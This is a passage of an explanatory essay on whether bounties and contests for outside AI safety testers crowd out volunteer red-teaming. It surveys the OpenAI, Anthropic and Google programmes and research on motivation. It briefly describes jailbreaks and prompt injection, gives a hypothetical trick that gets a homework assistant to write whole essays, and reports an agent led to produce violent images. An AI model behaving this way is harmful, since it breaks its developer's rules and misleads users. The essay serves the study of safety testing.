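# Would paying outside safety testers crowd out volunteer safety research?

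## Who tests AI models from outside, for pay and without it

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rely partly on people outside their staff to find out how the models misbehave. The companies pay some of these testers through rewards, contest prizes or contracts. Others volunteer as a hobby, for academic research, or because they worry about what the models might do. A volunteer is anyone the developer doesn't pay for this work, including a professor on a university salary.

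Economists and psychologists have argued for decades over whether offering people money can make them less willing to do what they used to do for free, an effect usually called crowding out. In AI, the worry is that if developers pay people to find flaws, hobbyists and academics will lose interest or move to paid testing, leaving fewer people who examine the models for their own reasons.

The worry that payment will drive away volunteers has become more practical in 2026 because the sums are rising fast. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security faults. In July, OpenAI (2026) had already doubled its reward for one kind of attack on its models' biology safeguards. Regulation may increase spending further. *Red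 Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act already includes red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses) for AI systems such as LLMs (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). Any rule that obliged developers to bring in outsiders would mean more contracts and more fees. If payment does drive volunteers away, developers could spend all this money and end up with less scrutiny than they had. But holding back rewards to protect volunteering would leave flaws unfound for no good reason if payment has no such effect.

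### Flaws, and where a report can go

A model flaw is behaviour of an AI model that is unsafe, harmful or against its developer's stated rules. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find and rewrite the code behind a fault, such as a login page that lets a stranger into somebody else's account. Nobody can fix a chatbot that gives dangerous advice when a user phrases the question as a poem in this way, because the behaviour comes from training on a vast body of text rather than from any single line of code. Some writers use "flaw" for both kinds of problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared reporting form for AI problems, uses the word for any set of conditions that allows a breach of a written or unwritten safety or security policy.

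Developers' reward schemes focus mainly on two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of questions. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an AI agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

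Suppose a school uses a homework assistant whose developer promises that it will explain things but never write a whole essay. A parent discovers that pasting in a page of headings and asking the assistant to "correct" it produces a finished essay seven times out of ten. This is a model flaw, and a good report of it would give the exact words the parent typed, the number of tries, the rule the essay breaks, and the details an engineer needs to repeat the test, which are the model, its version, and whether the parent used the website or an app. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

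The parent has several places to send it. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for each accepted report of a security fault, and a safety bounty is the same kind of offer for model flaws. An unpaid disclosure channel is an official way to report flaws that offers no money. For a long time, OpenAI took reports of model flaws only through an unpaid channel. In July 2024 it was telling bounty hunters that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", since they are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly, and it pointed them to a feedback form. The parent could also post a screenshot on social media, where many jailbreaks end up.

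### What the developers pay for

OpenAI (2026) partly reversed its policy on 25 March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. The programme pays mainly for reports of problems with agents, meaning AI systems that browse, click and send things on a user's behalf. A tester can earn a reward by showing that planted text hijacks someone else's agent, if the attack works at least half the time, or that an agent does something else with plausible and material harm. The programme also covers leaks of proprietary information and ways around OpenAI's account restrictions and bans. Ordinary jailbreaks still earn nothing. The parent's essay trick would earn nothing either, because OpenAI excludes breaches of its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI decides the amount of each reward, up to a maximum of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

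OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has paid few people. Days after the launch, the journalist Tom Quinn found two rewarded findings, at an average of $500. An undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, later put the total at six, with an average payout over the previous three months of $250, the programme's minimum. These figures exclude OpenAI's separate security and biology bounties. They are also some months old. The essay quotes the March announcement and gives the biology reward at its level before the July increase, so the count of six comes from the spring or early summer of 2026. The essay also says the programme started in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private trial before the public launch would explain the gap, but that is a guess.

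The author's preferred explanation for why there were so few payments is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. The essay also gives two less flattering explanations: too few people know about the programme, or OpenAI accepts too few submissions in order to spend less. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because OpenAI does not publish what it rejects. Whatever the reason, six small payments can hardly have pulled many volunteers away from what they were doing.

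OpenAI pays larger rewards for other kinds of findings. Its Bio Bounty pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets its latest model to answer a fixed set of biology questions it should refuse. Testers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. For ordinary security faults, the base reward is up to $30,000 for a critical fault in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses can take the total to $172,000. OpenAI had already raised the maximum base reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it changed the rewards in the middle of the scale and the extras. Pogorelec lists the extras: a multiplier for high-quality reports, separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features, and a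 five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at the higher tiers. A loyalty scheme favours people who do bounty work regularly over those who report a single curious finding.

Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what a tester can expect to earn. More than 4,500 people signed up for OpenAI's security bounty within months of its start in April 2023, and by mid-June the company had accepted 50 reports at about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 409 faults had been rewarded by March 2026. The recent average payment at that point was $590.95, according to Quinn's figures, so the maximum was about 170 times the average.

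Anthropic's safety bounty is almost entirely for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in the invite-only round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Testers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and get free access to a model for testing and a list of harmful biology questions it should refuse. They can submit at any time.

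One of Anthropic's stated aims for the bounty is to encourage people to use "one central legitimate channel" for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. So Anthropic intends its programme to displace some of the reporting and posting that people now do elsewhere, though this need not change who does the work or why. It made a similar change for ordinary security faults on 7 May 2026, when it stopped taking new reports through its vulnerability disclosure programme, a type of scheme that normally pays nothing, and sent people to its bug bounty.

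Google's reward programme for its AI products pays up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses, for showing that a flagship product can take harmful actions on its own, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for faults in AI products by the time the programme opened. Across all its reward programmes, Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers in 2024. As OpenAI did in 2024, Google excludes jailbreaks from the paid scheme but asks people to report them anyway.

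| Programme | What earns money | Highest reward | Who can take part | Source for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Public | SecurityWeek |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI |
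| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Faults in ordinary software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Pogorelec |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks and related abuse | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public | Expert Insights |

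Most of what hobbyists do with chatbots is missing from the second column. None of the five pays for getting a model to break character, insult somebody or explain tax evasion. Developers pay for ordinary software faults, for agents that do damage, and for one very hard kind of jailbreak in one subject. Some developers offer less than that. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, it found no bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, and at Meta only one for privacy and security faults.

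Contests are the other public way to earn money. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports participation in two large tests of the same safeguard, a set of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The first offered invited testers a bounty of up to $15,000, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, an average of at least sixteen hours each. None found a universal jailbreak. The second was a public demonstration in February 2025 that drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on it in one week.

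That demonstration opened on 3 February with no prize. Two days later Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants cleared every level, all on the sixth or seventh day, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The other 335 got nothing. A contestant who loses has still worked for a chance of money, and so doesn't fit well as either a paid tester or a volunteer. The results don't show what effect the prize had, because Anthropic published only totals for the whole week, with no count of how many people were trying before and after the prize was offered. Entrants who had been at it for days would also have improved anyway.

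Fixed targets may also shape what people try. Entrants in HackAPrompt, a global competition, nearly always had to make a model print a specific phrase. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) raises the question of whether this goal influenced the entrants' strategies.

Grants and contracts reach fewer people. By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications for its cybersecurity grants and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would help its own teams attack its systems, but it did not state a fee. Anthropic has thanked two firms, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, and a British government institute for attacking earlier versions of its filters. Salaried employees of such firms are outside testers, but they are not hobbyists whom payment might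 discourage.

### Who looks without pay

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Earlier attacks on AI models had mostly needed technical skill, but anyone who could write a sentence could try a jailbreak. Whenever a big company released a new model, people posted its first failures within hours.

Inie and colleagues studied this group early, interviewing 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with those most active in online discussions and asked each one for further names. The interviewees' job titles included assistant professor, PhD student, penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), game designer, artist, startup founder and "inventory at a weed farm". Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. A handful worked on professional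 red teams, so not all were volunteers, but most did their testing in their own time.

These testers had no formal organization. They met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, where they modified each other's prompts and posted the results. One interviewee estimated that the active core on Twitter was a dozen people at most, and the researchers also describe the group who published openly as fairly small. A single attack typically took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon, or up to a day for someone who planned to write it up. Few kept orderly records. Several had gathered scattered examples into blog posts on their own initiative, taking care to credit whoever had found each one.

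Professionals drew on this pool of volunteer work. One interviewee from a company red team recalled that the team used an academic framework for an early round of attacks, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Developers also used the best-known jailbreak collections. Much of volunteers' value to developers therefore comes from work they post publicly for anyone to copy, not only from the reports they submit through official forms. A decline in that public work would not show up in any company's count of reports received.

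Academics are the other large group of unpaid testers. They publish attacks as papers, and they often find flaws that affect several companies' models at once. Several times, researchers who had found such a flaw asked Longpre and colleagues where to report it, and the answer was usually a series of separate forms. The team reviewed twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including 14 academics, at 32 organisations. Many of the flaw researchers they talked to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited which flaw. Only three of the twelve systems accepted anonymous reports. Anyone who measured crowding out by counting unpaid reports would therefore miss a good deal of volunteer work, and the count could rise simply because more people had learned that the forms existed.

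Organised groups also test models, alongside lone hobbyists and laboratories. The experts Longpre's team consulted included people from AI Village, a community that runs hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public red-teaming exercises. Developers invite unpaid help too. In December 2024 OpenAI let safety researchers apply for early access to its newest models to look for new risks, and the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had announced no payment. Anthropic's contest also invited unpaid testing during the two days when it offered no prize.

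### What they say moves them

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were mainly intrinsically motivated, meaning that they tested models because they found it interesting or enjoyable. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Another described idly wondering whether a model would do something, then getting stuck in an unplanned hour or two of trial and error. Some were making art. One had asked for a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a scene of them discussing their feelings and hugging, and liked it better.

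Interviewees also often mentioned concern about harm, though its strength varied widely. One man wanted to show the public that the safeguards on these models break down as soon as a clever opponent attacks them, because he did not want the head of OpenAI, or anybody else, to believe that the company had the technology under control. Another wanted to warn programmers off products that a prompt injection would wreck. He described a website that wrote illustrated stories for children; after he explained the attack to its makers, they got it to produce pictures of beheadings. Several interviewees doubted that the rude or racist outputs that drew the most press attention were the harms that mattered.

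Outside rewards were present from the start, though. Many of the interviewees mentioned credit from other people or attention on social media, and one had a post that a hundred thousand people saw. This is image motivation, which means doing something because of what it shows others, or oneself, about one's character or skill. Others wanted to stay employable in a changing field, and one said, in what he called a banal answer, that he wanted somebody to hire him to do this. So the work was not purely a hobby before money arrived, and at least a few of these people were hoping to be paid.

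The researchers use words with set ranges instead of exact counts: "most" means more than 14 of the 28, "many" or "several" 7 to 13, "some" 4 to 6, and "few" 2 or 3. They wanted to map the kinds of motive that exist, so one unusual person was as useful to them as ten typical ones. For the same reason, their findings shouldn't be read as percentages of all volunteer testers.

The sample is also skewed. A search that starts with the busiest posters and follows their contacts will find sociable people who enjoy an audience, and will tend to miss those who report privately to a developer, work in other languages or tried it once and gave up. Of twelve practitioners approached who were not men, only four agreed to an interview. People also like to describe themselves flatteringly, and fun or public spirit is easier to admit to than ambition. The accounts may still be true, but these biases make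 it hard to say how common each motive was, even during that winter.

More recently, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse the collections of hostile prompts that developers and researchers use to test models in bulk. Their reasons ranged from watching the jailbreaks that people share to filling technical or regulatory gaps. Filling a regulatory gap is a reason one would expect from someone doing a job. The earlier study's 28 interviewees came from a different population and were asked about different work, so comparing the two groups can't show that testers have become less playful.

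The earlier study is most useful for its timing. Its last interviews took place in January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed, and OpenAI opened its first bug bounty that April. The interviews therefore record what motivated people before developers had offered outsiders much money for this work. That makes them a decent baseline, but they can't show what effect the money had. None of the studies discussed here followed up with the same 28 people to ask what they do now. Some have probably got the job they wanted. Others may have stopped for reasons unrelated to pay, because the novelty that so many of them mentioned does not last four years.

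Some models have also become harder to break. In 2022 an amateur could expect a result within an afternoon. By early 2025, Anthropic's 183 invited testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on its filters without finding one universal jailbreak. Cruder tricks may still work on less guarded models, but the quick, funny successes that drew people in are much rarer on the best-protected systems. That alone could explain a fall in casual testing since 2022, so anyone who found such a fall would have to separate this effect from that of bounties before attributing it to payment.

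## What would count as crowding out

Even if payment clearly caused a fall in unpaid testing, there could be several explanations. Paid testers might have stopped enjoying the work, their unpaid friends might have given up, or everyone might be as keen as before but busy with paid work. People call all of these crowding out, but a developer would have to prevent each one differently.

### Five effects with one name

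Suppose the parent who got a homework assistant to write whole essays keeps looking for such tricks on Sunday evenings because he likes it, and posts what he finds. The assistant's developer then opens a safety bounty.

A volunteer who tests on Sundays might earn a bounty and afterwards find that testing feels like work, so he tests when money is offered and otherwise watches television. This is motivational crowding out, in which an offer of payment lowers a person's non-monetary motives. To establish it, researchers would have to observe him over several free Sundays with no bounty available and find that he tests less than he did before the bounty opened.

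The bounty can have this effect even if he tests more than before. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, define crowding out by comparing a reward's total effect with the effect it would have by changing costs and benefits alone. If the money by itself should have added six hours a month and he adds only two, the missing four are crowding out. If his hours fall below where they started, the crowding out is "strong". They describe an experiment in which 192 German students could contribute to a common project. With no bonus, the students gave 37 units on average, though giving 25 would have earned each of them the most. When the highest contributor could win a large bonus, they gave 53, but the most profitable contribution had risen to 50. The amount they gave beyond the most profitable contribution therefore fell from 12 units to 3.

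The size of the reward matters too. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), a survey of the evidence, describes a study of Swiss volunteers by Frey and Goette. Volunteers worked more when payments were larger, but being paid at all reduced their work by about four hours, and at the median payment they worked less than they would have unpaid. If safety testers respond the same way, OpenAI's $250 minimum reward is more likely to crowd out volunteer research than its $50,000 biology reward.

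Suppose the parent likes essay tricks as much as ever but has only his Sundays free, and he spends them on the attacks that the bounty pays for. This is diversion, because his time has moved from unpaid, self-chosen work to paid work while his motives stayed the same. Frey and Jegen distinguish this from motivational crowding because the change is in what the person gives up to do the unpaid work, not in what he wants. His unpaid hours would fall by about as much as his paid hours rose, and he would go back to essay tricks if the bounty closed.

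Anyone who looks only at paid work can easily miss diversion from unpaid work. In *Will There Be Blood*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards raised donations, but that a substantial part of the increase came from donors who left unrewarded drives nearby. A developer that counts only the reports submitted to its own bounty would overstate its gain in the same way. Testers' total hours are not fixed, though, and paid work can also increase unpaid work. *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover* found that people on a question-and-answer platform who began to take paid questions gave 9.4% to 40.8% more free answers in the short run than people who did not.

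The bounty could also affect people it doesn't pay. Suppose the parent has a neighbour who also tests chatbots, but her tricks fall outside the bounty's rules. She hears what the company paid him and loses motivation. This is a spillover, an effect of paying some people on others who remain unpaid. Researchers can detect it by comparing volunteers who know about the payments, or who work alongside paid testers, with volunteers who do neither.

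A volunteer could lose motivation without resenting anyone. A former improvisational comedian interviewed by Inie and colleagues said that part of the fun was publishing what he had got a model to do and playing with the people who responded. If those people move to paid work that they can't discuss, he loses his audience. But in a field experiment with some 100,000 blood donors, which Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) summarises, people who were offered a reward were more likely to bring others along. Giving blood with a friend is more sociable than filing a bug report, so this may not carry over to bounties, but a public contest could well have the same effect.

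Payment may also change who takes part without changing how the parent or the neighbour behaves. For example, a professional bounty hunter who had never used a chatbot might see the reward and join in. This is selection, and researchers can recognise it by following individuals, who behave as before even though the average tester is a different sort of person. Many newcomers can join. *AI Safety Bounties*, a proposal for bounty programmes, puts the turnout for traditional bug bounties at roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, or 200 people for a $10,000 prize.

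Survey results can easily make selection look like motivational crowding out. If money displaces enjoyment, people who are paid should report less of it, a hypothesis in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026). But the same pattern would appear if money had attracted people who enjoyed the work less to begin with. Telling the two apart would require answers from the same people before and after the payments.

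The last possibility is that the bounty overloads the developer's staff. The parent sends as many reports as before, and they are just as careful, but reviewers are busy with hundreds of hopeful ones that the bounty has brought in. He waits longer for an answer, and fewer of the flaws he reports get fixed. Hopeful reports can far outnumber useful ones. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty*, which asked the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, drew 295 submissions and rewarded nine.

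### The argument against paying

The worry about bounties usually runs these effects together. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Much unpaid flaw-finding rests on enjoyment, standing or concern for others.
2. Paying some testers weakens those motives or draws effort away.
3. Paid work does not replace what is lost, in amount or in kind.

Therefore paying outside testers harms volunteer research, and may harm safety.

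If premises 1 and 2 are true, volunteer research suffers, whether or not anybody makes up for the loss. The conclusion that safety suffers too also depends on premise 3. Diversion doesn't depend on premise 1, because money can draw away volunteers who test in the hope of a job as easily as those who test for fun.

Premise 1 would be false if most of the valid flaws that volunteers find came from people who were only waiting for a job or a fee. The interviews by Inie and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for the winter of 2022–23, but they describe the people and not what each of them found. If a small group of enthusiasts finds most of the flaws, their motives matter more than those of the many people who take part occasionally. Interest also doesn't always come before an organised event, since some of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed became interested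 in red teaming by taking part in competitions.

Because premise 2 contains an "or", refuting it requires showing both that testers who receive money do as much unpaid testing as before and that the volunteers around them keep up their own. Even that would not fully clear bounties, because when reviewers are swamped, volunteers can be as keen and as busy as ever and achieve less. To cover this case, the argument would need to include the further claim that paying for reports can also waste the unpaid effort that remains.

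Premise 3 would fail if paid testers found as many flaws as the volunteers had, and of the same types. The number is easier to check than the types. As for the types, Longpre and colleagues list what outside reporters can add to a developer's own work, including a wider range of subject knowledge, new approaches, independence, and greater speed and throughput. Paying testers can clearly add speed and throughput, and it can add subject knowledge if the developer knows which subjects to ask about. Independence is harder to get this way, since the company under test is the one paying. Existing bounties also cover so little of what volunteers look at that paid testers seem unlikely to find the same types of flaws for now, however many they find.

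### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the effects combine. Suppose 200 volunteers average half a valid finding each per year, or 100 in total. A developer then starts a paid programme and hires 20 of them, along with 10 newcomers. The 30 paid testers average 4 findings each per year, eight times the volunteers' rate, which is roughly what one would expect if they went from five hours a week to forty. The other 180 volunteers lose some enthusiasm and produce 10% fewer findings each.

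| | Before the programme | With the programme | If paid testers make only 0.5 findings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 volunteers who stay unpaid | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| 20 volunteers who take paid work | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 newcomers | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| All findings | 100 | 201 | 96 |

Volunteer findings fall from 100 to 81. Of the 19 lost findings, 10 are diversion, because the 20 people who used to make them now work for pay. The other 9 are a spillover, lost because people who were never paid became less motivated. The newcomers' 40 findings are due to selection. The example assumes that somebody reads every report, so it leaves out reviewers' attention.

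The community loses 20 volunteers and those who remain do less, but the total number of flaws found doubles. A hobbyist who complains that the bounty has weakened the volunteer community and a developer who boasts of record findings can therefore both be right.

Something like this may have happened at Debian, a free operating system that volunteers build. In the autumn of 2006 a group called Dunc-Tank, which included Debian's elected leader, set out to pay the project's two release managers for a month's full-time work each, so that the next version would come out on 4 December, according to LWN's *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org*. Seventeen people signed a protest, *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"*, in which Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues (2006) wrote that the payments had created a two-class project and that contributors were leaving or cutting back as a result. One of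 the two paid managers, Andreas Barth, agreed that some people who used to do good work had "reduced their involvement drastically", as Byfield reported in *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash*. Another developer, who had signed the protest, insisted that there had been no conspiracy and no undermining. That is consistent with the protest, because people can lose motivation without conspiring to undermine a project.

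Meanwhile the paid work got done, though the release still missed its date. An interviewee told Tay (2007) that the number of bugs serious enough to block the release fell from 200 to 100 while the first manager worked full-time, and then to 75 or 50 during Barth's month. The count might have fallen anyway as the deadline approached, and a handful of angry developers out of about a thousand may not be much of a loss. Jaspert and colleagues had asked at the outset how anyone would compare the results with a Debian that had paid nobody. No such comparison was possible, so the case shows that unpaid contributors can object strongly to payments for others, but not how much work was lost because they objected.

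Changing a single number in the invented example turns the gain in total findings into a loss. In the last column of the table, the paid testers make half a finding each, no more than a volunteer did, and total findings drop to 96. The break-even point is about 0.63 findings per paid tester. A programme could easily fall short of that if it paid only for something very hard, like the universal jailbreak that none of Anthropic's invited testers found. Anthropic did learn something about its filters from their failure, but a count of findings leaves that out.

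A steeper slowdown among the unpaid volunteers could not push total findings below the original 100, because the paid testers alone produce 120. But with the same 30 paid testers and the same 10% slowdown, a community of more than 2,220 volunteers would lose more findings than the programme added. Spillover therefore deserves the most attention when a developer pays only a few people in a large community, as most public bounties do.

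All of this counts every finding equally. The programme would still have done harm overall if the 19 lost findings were of a kind that no paid tester looks for and each mattered more than about six paid ones.

The split between diversion and lost motivation also depends on what would have happened without the programme. Suppose the models became harder to break that year, which would have slowed every volunteer by 10% in any case. The 200 volunteers would then have made 90 findings without the programme, and the programme prevented only the 9 that its 20 recruits would have contributed. That loss is entirely diversion, because the money reduced nobody's motivation, yet every figure in the middle column is the same.

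### Two hard cases

If a developer hires a hobbyist to do exactly what she did before, her unpaid hours drop to zero and the count of volunteers falls. But no research is lost if she still picks her own targets and can still publish what she finds. It makes more sense to count her as diverted only to the extent that her employer decides what she tests. In the worked example, this would reduce the loss to 9 flaws if the 20 recruits still find the same 10 among their 80.

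Such people are common in open-source software. Michlmayr, Robles and Barahona quote an account saying that most of the paid developers of GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers, had once been volunteers and that "their hobby became their job." *Contributions, Collaborations, and Transitions* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 volunteers on the programming language Rust whom companies later hired. It found no statistically significant change in how often they contributed, how large their changes were, which tasks they preferred or how likely they were to collaborate. With so few people, the study could have missed moderate changes, and nearly all of them were already core developers. The code records also can't show whether the developers would continue if the salary stopped, which is what we would need to know to detect motivational crowding out. As for other people's reactions,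 13% of 650 online comments about such moves were negative, but some of those were about the hiring company, and a negative comment doesn't show that a volunteer quit.

The other case is an academic who studies how chatbots flatter their users and switches to biology jailbreaks because a bounty pays for them. She still works for the university, keeps the same hours and may enjoy the new topic just as much, so measures of hours or enthusiasm would show no change. This is still diversion, because money has replaced her own judgment in choosing the question. Detecting it requires comparing what she works on before and after the bounty, and asking whether she would have switched if the developer had merely announced that biology was its main concern. If she would have, she switched because of the developer's concern rather than the payment.

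How much money it takes to get AI safety researchers to change topics is an open question, but economists have measured this for biomedical scientists. Using data from the US National Institutes of Health, Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes substantial funding to get scientists to work on even slightly different topics. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a small change of direction at an extra $1 million a year. Anthropic's top reward is far less, at $35,000. But the price is probably much lower in AI, because a biomedical scientist may have a laboratory and staff to redirect, while a researcher who breaks chatbots can try a new subject in an afternoon.

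The switch may not be a loss, either. Myers also found that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursued the targeted grants might more than offset the extra cost of steering research. The academic's change of topic would harm safety only if her old question mattered more than her new one and nobody else could have taken up the old one.

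## How payment can weaken or strengthen a motive

A tester with one free day a week has an obvious reason to spend it on work that pays. It is less obvious why payment would make him enjoy that work less or care less about it. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations, and each would call for a different remedy. For example, a larger bounty could reduce motivation further if testers dislike being steered by payment, but it should solve the problem if they were insulted by a small sum.

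### Paying people to play

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci published an experiment in which college students played with Soma, a puzzle made of blocks. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) describe its three sessions in *Pay Enough*. In the first, everyone played freely. In the second, Deci paid one group for solving the puzzle and left a control group unpaid. In the third he paid nobody, and the students who had been paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than the control group.

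This challenged the behaviourist view that rewarding an activity makes people do more of it. Deci's explanation assumed that people infer their own motives much as an outsider would, from their actions and circumstances. A student who solves puzzles for nothing concludes that he must like them, while one who earns a dollar for each can attribute his effort to the money and has no reason to continue when it stops. Psychologists call this overjustification.

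Deci and his colleague Richard Ryan later developed a broader theory, called self-determination theory. It holds that people stay interested in an activity when they feel that they chose it, that they are good at it and that it connects them to others. A reward can weaken the feeling of choice, because someone else now seems to be in charge, but it can also strengthen the feeling of being good at something. So the theory doesn't predict that every reward does harm, and the early experiments supported this. Praise raised people's interest, and surprise rewards didn't reduce it, presumably because people couldn't have been working for a reward they didn't know about.

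Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 of these experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Their main measure was how much of the activity people chose to do once the reward was no longer offered.

| What earned the reward | Nearest equivalent for a tester | Effect on later unpaid activity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task, finished or not | An hourly contract | −0.40 |
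| Finishing the task | A flat fee for each completed test | −0.36 |
| Doing the task well | A bounty that pays more for better findings | −0.28 |

The number d is the gap between the average rewarded person and the average unrewarded person, measured in standard deviations. If activity follows a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person was less active than about 66% of unrewarded people. At −0.28 the figure is 61%. These effects are moderate. The effects on how interesting people said the task was were smaller, at −0.15 when the reward was for working on the task and −0.17 when it was for finishing it. A survey of whether testers still enjoyed their hobby could therefore miss much of the change in their activity.

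Payment for doing well weakened motivation the least, which fits the theory, because people paid for a good result also learn that they are competent. On this evidence, a graded bounty is, if anything, slightly less likely to weaken testers' motivation than an hourly contract.

The psychologists Cameron and Pierce (1996) read the same literature differently. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, they defended their earlier analysis of about 100 studies, which had found harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. The reward had to be tangible, expected, and given simply for doing the task, however well or badly people did it. If they are right, an hourly contract might do a little harm, but a bounty for valid findings would do none.

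Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Frey and Jegen list the objections: it left out nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers, compared some rewarded groups with the wrong control groups, and included boring tasks. The objection about boring tasks seems right, since people can't lose interest they never had, and including such tasks will pull the estimate towards zero. But it also means that Deci and colleagues' result applies only to things people already like doing, which covers a hobbyist's jailbreaks but not most paid work.

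### Doubts about the laboratory

Both sides were arguing over much the same experiments, which differ greatly from AI testing. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all of them used simple tasks such as solving puzzles or drawing pictures, often with children. One of the founding studies picked the nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in drawing. Attacking a chatbot can take a skilled adult a whole afternoon. That might make the effect larger, since Frey and Jegen report that rewards did more harm to performance when the problems were complicated. But the effect might be smaller for testers who are paid repeatedly, such as someone who earns twenty bounties a year. The behaviourists Reiss and Sushinsky objected in 1975 that experimenters usually rewarded people only once, so the experiments showed little about what a long run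 of rewards would do.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) raised a more basic problem in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, which reviewed more than 100 tests. Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian in an interview, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, that the typical test had only 15 participants and that none reported time spent, output and speed together. These measures can move in opposite directions. Deci's 1971 experiment measured time, but if a student who used to solve four puzzles in half an hour now solves four in twenty minutes, a researcher who records only time will conclude that he has lost interest, even though he is working faster.

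Small samples can produce large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish large effects than null results. A meta-analysis that pools many such studies can therefore overstate the effect. The figures in the table may still be right, but the true effects could well be smaller.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then ran a larger test of their own, using cookies. People volunteered to taste and rate them for no pay, only more cookies at the end, and did not know they were in a study. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents for each cookie they rated. They rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group, and did it 29% faster. At the start of the second session, they learned that the pay had stopped. They still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group, and rated them faster. They spent a little less time on it, but that difference could have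 been due to chance. Another group knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid, and the researchers found no harm in that group either.

People who had unexpectedly lost their pay did seem to give sloppier ratings, which Esteves-Sorenson thinks is how people behave when they feel let down. A careless report may be worse for a developer than no report, because somebody has to read it.

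The cookie test is good evidence that payment doesn't reliably reduce enjoyment. It is much weaker evidence about pride or public spirit, because eating a cookie takes no skill and doesn't help anyone else.

### Control and support

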